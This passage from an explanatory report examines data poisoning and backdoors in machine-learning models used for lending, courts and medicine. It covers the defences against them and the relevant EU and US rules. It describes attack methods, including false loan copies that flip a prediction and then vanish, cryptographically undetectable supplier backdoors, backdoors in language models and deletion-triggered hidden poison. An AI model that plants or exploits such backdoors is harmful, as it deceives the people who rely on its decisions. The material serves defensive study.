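| Mammography | 20% | 86% | 29% | 84% |
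| Average of 30 datasets | 53% | 94% | 65% | 97% |

The credit data resisted a single falsely labelled copy much better than most datasets did, for reasons the study does not establish, but three copies overcame most of that resistance. Copies labelled with the true outcome changed only one correct prediction in the whole experiment, so the false label caused the damage. Average performance on the other test cases barely changed.

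TabPFN's decision is a weighted vote over the past cases. If $a_j$ is the weight it gives to row $j$, and the weights add up to one, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong outcome})=\sum_{j:\,y_j\ \text{is wrong}}a_j$$

When one copy reversed a prediction, it received on average 31% of the weight, too little to decide the prediction alone. But it also raised the weight of the genuine rows with the wrong outcome from 11% to 45%, and together with the copy they had a clear majority. TabICL instead turns each case into a vector and, roughly, picks the outcome whose past cases have the closest average vector. One false copy hardly moves that average, but it turns the new case's own vector towards the wrong outcome.

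Ordinary models trained on the same poisoned table were also vulnerable. One false copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions by a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and 52% by CatBoost, which adds up the results of many small trees. It reversed 1.8% for logistic regression. The forest's result is expected, because each tree usually learns from a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, and keeps splitting until the cases in each branch have the same outcome. The false copy can therefore decide the answer in most of the trees. Logistic regression fits one formula to all the rows, which limits the influence of each, but it was also the least accurate of the five models on clean data.

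Attacks on overall accuracy have had milder effects. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared tabular foundation models with XGBoost, a widely used method based on many small decision trees, which was retrained on each corrupted table. One attack reversed the outcomes of the cases with the most close neighbours. Across 24 datasets, this lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points for TabPFN, 3.3 for TabICL, 4.8 for XGBoost and 2.8 for a small neural network. The paper concludes that models like TabPFN and TabICL are "uniquely sensitive" to such attacks, but its own figures for XGBoost contradict this.

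In another test, Biloš and colleagues placed a mislabelled example at the centre of a class, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 points or less for TabPFN, TabICL and XGBoost. A false row does the most damage to predictions for cases that closely resemble it.

A false loan record affects a model trained on the lender's data only after the lender retrains it. But if a tabular foundation model reads a live table, the false record affects its next prediction, and the attacker can delete the record afterwards. Alparslan points out that this attack is easiest for someone who records past cases and also submits an application of their own. Such an employee could add a few copies of that application marked as repaid, wait for the approval and then remove them. Unless the lender had saved the table used for that prediction, an auditor could not reconstruct why the model approved the application.

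The exact copy is also the easiest version to catch, because the lender can search the table for rows identical to the new case before each prediction. In the experiments, this search found every poisoned row and raised a false alarm for about 2% of cases on clean data. It would miss a row that was merely similar, and Alparslan did not measure how similar a row would have to be to reverse the prediction.

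Partition voting could also limit near-copies. Running the model on 50 separate parts of the table needs no extra training, but with 2,400 past cases, each vote would be based on about 48 of them.

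## Tampering by suppliers and what buyers can check, since 2022

Only someone who holds the table of past cases can split it into parts. Many lenders, courts and hospitals buy a model that another company trained, and some never see the training data. That company could tamper with the training process or the finished model as well as the data, so it has more power than anyone who only contributes records.

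### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan model. The model uses each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It passes the bank's accuracy test on loans that the firm never saw. But the firm has planted a backdoor, and with a secret key it can work out a tiny change to any application that turns a refusal into an approval, perhaps just altering the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants whom the bank would otherwise refuse.

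The accuracy test misses the backdoor because applications with the change that triggers it almost never occur by chance. If one application in a trillion had that change, a test on 10,000 loans would have a one in 100 million chance of including one.

The paper proves that cleverer tests can fail too. Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the tampered version. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ satisfies

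$$\big\lvert\Pr[T\text{ flags }\tilde h]-\Pr[T\text{ flags }h]\big\rvert\le\text{a negligible amount}$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If no efficient test can tell backdoored models from untampered ones, an efficient test that wrongly flags 5% of untampered models would also flag only about 5% of backdoored ones, which is no better than guessing.

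A supplier can provably hide such a backdoor in any model if the buyer can only submit applications and see the decisions. This assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as digital signatures also require. Even a buyer who has seen several doctored applications cannot produce a new one. But a buyer who can read the model's code might notice the extra part, because the researchers did not try to disguise it.

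A stronger result holds even if the buyer can inspect the architecture, weights, training data and the random numbers that the supplier reports using. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. It assumes either that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no fast solution, or that there is no fast way to find a faint pattern in random data.

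The stronger proof does not extend to the deep networks that read scans. It also does not apply to penalised logistic regression, which has exactly one best set of weights for each training set, so a buyer who has the data can refit the model and compare the weights.

Training a suspect network further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent does not change it. Adding random noise to each application can defeat a backdoor that relies on changes smaller than the noise, but a supplier who knows the amount of noise can plan for it. The buyer could also demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training, but would have to control the random numbers used in it too. Such a proof would be little use to a bank that relies on the supplier to design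 the training.

### Why contributors cannot hide as well

Tampering is much harder to hide for someone who supplies only labelled records. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a secret rule through the labels of its training examples. The rule $V(x)$ is 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The training that plants this rule learns it from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule.

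If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of inputs with the trigger and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of those without it, the defender's copy is wrong on a share

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr(V=1)+\varepsilon_0\Pr(V=0)$$

of inputs. With failure rates of 5% and 1%, and the trigger in half the examples, that is 3%. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model to learn, so the attack would fail. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

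However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a bank might have none until it has uncovered several frauds. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key. It therefore gives more reassurance about a hired annotator, who controls only labels, than about a hospital that can alter its scans.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, describes a defence that does not depend on detecting the backdoor. A backdoored model with good overall accuracy gives wrong answers on only a few inputs. The buyer can avoid those inputs by running the model on random cases and working out the applicant's result from the answers.

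Suppose the true score is a linear function of the features. The buyer chooses two random cases on a straight line through the applicant, so that each case alone looks like an ordinary random draw. If they lie 4 and 5 units from the applicant in the same direction and the model scores them 12 and 13, the score rises by 1 per unit, so the applicant's score is 8. This result doesn't depend on the score the model would give the applicant directly. The buyer repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so that an occasional false answer has little effect.

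The process magnifies small errors. If each of the two scores could be wrong by 0.1, the result could be wrong by 0.9. The basic theorem requires the model's error on most cases to be at most $1/(20n)$ of the error the buyer will accept in the final result, where $n$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is 1/400. The paper also gives a less demanding version for random noise in the true outcomes and a stricter one for curved formulas (polynomials).

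For yes-or-no outcomes, a different method can rebuild a clean copy of the whole model if a few simple patterns in the features account for the true outcomes, as in a decision tree with only a few questions. In the paper's example, the method still works if the suspect model is wrong on a share of cases of the order of $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is 0.25%, ignoring constant factors.

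Real lending does not meet these conditions. A credit model that is wrong about 10% of borrowers is far too inaccurate. The proofs also assume that cases are spread evenly over the possible range, whereas income and loan size tend to rise together. The researchers call their results preliminary and say removal is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. A lender with 10,000 trustworthy loans can fit its own logistic regression in seconds. Avoiding retraining would matter more for a large diagnostic network, but there is no evidence that real diagnoses follow such simple formulas.

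### Tracing records and capping contributors

Buyers and developers can also use more ordinary checks, such as a log of which contributor sent each record and when. If the ten invented defaults all came from one lender, this log would have exposed them, because an analyst could see that every loan the lender reported in the district had defaulted, while only 10% of the others had. The analyst could also use the log to find the lender's other records.

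A log shows where a record came from but not whether it is true. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a fake-appointment scenario in which 200 to 500 people would recite scripted symptoms to real doctors over 12 to 18 months, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. The hospital would create the false records itself, so their origin would look legitimate. Abtahi and colleagues also note that hospital archives often lack information about where their data came from.

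A developer can also cap the share of records from each contributor. Suppose one contributor supplies a share $c$ of a group's records and marks them all as defaults, and the default rate among the other records is $r$. The group's apparent rate is then $c+(1-c)r$, which stays below the lender's threshold $T$ as long as

$$c<\frac{T-r}{1-r}$$

For the small district, with $r=10\%$ and $T=20\%$, the cap must be below 11.1%. A 10% cap would let the attacker add four invented defaults to the 40 real loans. The apparent default rate would be 8 in 44, or 18%, and the lender would still approve typical applicants there.

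The cap has to apply to each group separately. A 10% limit on the whole file would allow 1,000 invented loans, all of which could be in one district. But caps on small groups can remove most of their data. If one bank made 30 of the district's 40 loans and ten other lenders made one each, a 10% cap would keep only one of the bank's loans and leave 11 in total.

A contributor could also get round a cap by using several identities. And a cap does little against backdoors if a few hundred marked examples are enough to plant one, as experiments on language models suggest. In another example from Abtahi and colleagues, 50 hospitals supply 20,000 images each, and one hospital's images include 250 poisoned ones. Each hospital supplies 2% of the data, so even a 2% cap would exclude nothing.

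### A test set that contributors cannot touch

Testing on the poisoned file made refusing loans in the district look correct. A lender could have found the error by testing on separate loans whose outcomes it had checked against its own payment records. A hospital could run the same kind of test on scans whose biopsy results it obtained itself.

A trusted set needs enough cases from each group. Suppose the model forecasts a 28% default rate in the district when the true rate is 10%. If four or fewer of 30 trusted loans from the district had defaulted, the lender could reject the forecast at the usual 5% significance level. The chance of this is 82%. A random sample would need about 7,500 loans to include 30 from the district, so the lender should collect trusted loans district by district. Even then, it would need three quarters of all the real loans in this district.

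Once the model starts refusing everyone in the district, the lender sees no new outcomes there that could prove it wrong. To test the model, the lender would have to set aside trusted loan records beforehand, or approve a few applicants at random and accept some losses.

A trusted test set can reveal general damage to a model and harm to the groups the set covers, but it will almost never reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test cases do not contain the trigger that activates it.

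### Comparing models from different suppliers or dates

A second model can expose a backdoor when someone uses it. If an applicant's doctored form triggers the backdoor in one supplier's model, an unrelated model would probably still reject the application. But models that haven't been tampered with also disagree often. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors disagree on 18% of cases, or 1,800 in 10,000 loan applications. Unless staff review every disagreement, a doctored application could easily get through.

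Comparing disagreement by group makes some attacks much easier to see. After the attack on the small district, the new model rejects all 40 real borrowers that the old one approved. The disagreement rate among these borrowers is 100%, but 40 cases hardly change the overall rate.

Comparing recent versions of a model can give only a brief warning of a slow attack. Suppose the lender retrains every month and compares its three latest versions, while the attacker adds one invented default a month. In the sixth month the default forecast passes 20%, and the newest version refuses the district's borrowers while the two before it still accept them. Two months later all three versions refuse them, so the comparison no longer shows a difference. Even in the sixth month, staff might think that repayment in the district had really got worse.

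MEDLEY, an untested monitoring scheme that Abtahi and colleagues propose for hospitals, relies on comparisons like these. In radiology, doctors would look for patterns of disagreement in particular patient groups. For organ allocation, a committee would compare the model's recommendations with an established medical score and with clinical judgement. The paper does not assess the scheme's cost or whether clinics could run it. Comparing suppliers would fail if their products shared a poisoned base model. In one of the paper's scenarios, such a model reaches 50 to 200 institutions.

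### Does privacy law hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law protects attackers as well as patients. A hospital would have to look for patterns across many people's records to notice the scripted appointments. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both restrict such analysis, and according to the paper, most institutions avoid it on identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. A hospital might therefore need evidence of fraud before it could justify the search.

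The paper's account of the law weakens this argument. It acknowledges that HIPAA allows data use for health care operations and that the GDPR allows processing for legitimate security interests, and it concludes that hospitals face practical hurdles, not "insurmountable legal barriers". The paper also relies partly on GDPR limits on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, but leaving a suspicious record out of a training set probably has no such effect on the patient, who still receives the same care.

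The argument is more persuasive as a description of how cautious hospitals behave than as a claim about what the law forbids. A hospital could reduce the difficulty by setting up a security programme and documenting its legal basis before it suspects anyone.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows more organisations, including those that only use a high-risk system, to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender or hospital that compares results across ethnic groups could find a poisoning attack that widened the gap between them, although the permission is not specifically about poisoning.

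### Deleting suspect records

Once a lender suspects a contributor, it can delete that contributor's records and retrain the model. This fully removes the attack only if the lender finds all the false records. In the unpenalised district example, deleting six of the ten invented defaults lowers the forecast to 18%, so lending resumes. Deleting only three leaves 11 defaults in 47 loans, or 23%, and the refusals continue.

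Backdoors are harder to remove by deleting known poisoned records and retraining. In the earlier example of 250 marked records in a file of 10,000, deleting half of the marked records lowers the forecast for marked cases only from 84% to 74%. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) found the same problem in models with planted triggers. When they knew about only some of the poisoned examples, retraining without those examples undid about 41% of the poisoning. Their own method, which weakens the weights that matter most to the known examples, undid about 94% and lowered average accuracy by 1.41%.

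That method is a form of approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain records. Unlearning takes much less computation than retraining a large network, but *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports that several practical methods failed to remove the effects of indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and an attack that adds random noise to training inputs. The researchers conclude that unlearning currently offers little benefit over retraining.

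These results may differ because of the kind of poison involved. A trigger can depend on a fairly separate set of weights, which a method can weaken without much other damage. The effects of poison without a trigger may be mixed up with what the model learned from genuine records. Even in a simple model, an adjustment that takes little compute can fall short, as did the summed influence estimates for the ten invented defaults.

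A lender that uses partition voting can completely remove the effect of suspect records by deleting them and retraining only the models that used them. This takes less computation than retraining every model, because each record affected only one.

Attackers can exploit deletion too. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds harmful records and others that cancel their effect, then asks the developer to delete the second group. For example, 90 invented repaid loans would hide the ten invented defaults by keeping the district's default rate at 14 in 140, or 10%. When the developer deletes those 90, the rate rises to 28%. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that poisoned records can also slow down unlearning methods that come with a guarantee, reducing their advantage over retraining. Developers should therefore retest a model after any deletion, including one that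 a contributor requested.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU has a binding rule on data poisoning, but it does not yet apply to credit, justice or medical systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and on pre-trained components.

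The article does not specify a test or a poisoning rate that a model must withstand. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Technical standards could eventually specify a test, but the EU postponed the rules partly because those standards were late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A targeted attack may barely change average performance, so a standard that measured only the average would miss it.

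High-risk uses under Annex III of the EU AI Act include assessing a person's creditworthiness, though not detecting financial fraud. They also include some police assessments of the risk of reoffending and tools that help judges apply the law to a case. A bail tool in an EU country would probably fall under one of these two categories. Medical AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device.

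National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the starting dates and set these rules for systems already on the market:

| System | Rules apply from | Unchanged systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Private lender's credit model | 2 December 2027 | Exempt |
| Tool intended for courts or police | 2 December 2027 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
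| Medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | Exempt, unless intended for public authorities |

A credit model trained on poisoned data and sold before December 2027 may therefore never come under Article 15, unless its design changes significantly. The amended article does not specify whether retraining on new records counts as such a change.

The main duty falls on the provider, normally the company that develops and sells the system. If that company planted the backdoor, the attacker is responsible for preventing the attack. A bank that has a model built and uses it under its own name is the provider, so it could not leave the duty to its contractor. Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which describes a hacker better than a hospital with a right to contribute data. But its separate requirement on training data is not limited to unauthorised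 third parties.

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of software components, but the list does not have to include training records. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that manufacturers address such risks in their applications. The guidance is not binding and does not prescribe a poisoning test. Abtahi and colleagues found that regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks on medical AI.

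US bank practice grew out of guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. The agencies advised banks to check the models they buy as well as those they build. For a bought model, banks should get test results and evidence of how it was developed from the supplier, compare its forecasts with their own later outcomes, and compare it with alternatives. These steps could uncover some poisoning, but the guidance dealt with mistakes and misuse and did not include a test against deliberately false records.

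NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning describes the main kinds of poisoning, the known defences and their limits, but it is voluntary. A buyer could make part of it binding with a contract that names the attacks a supplier must test for and gives the buyer access to the results.
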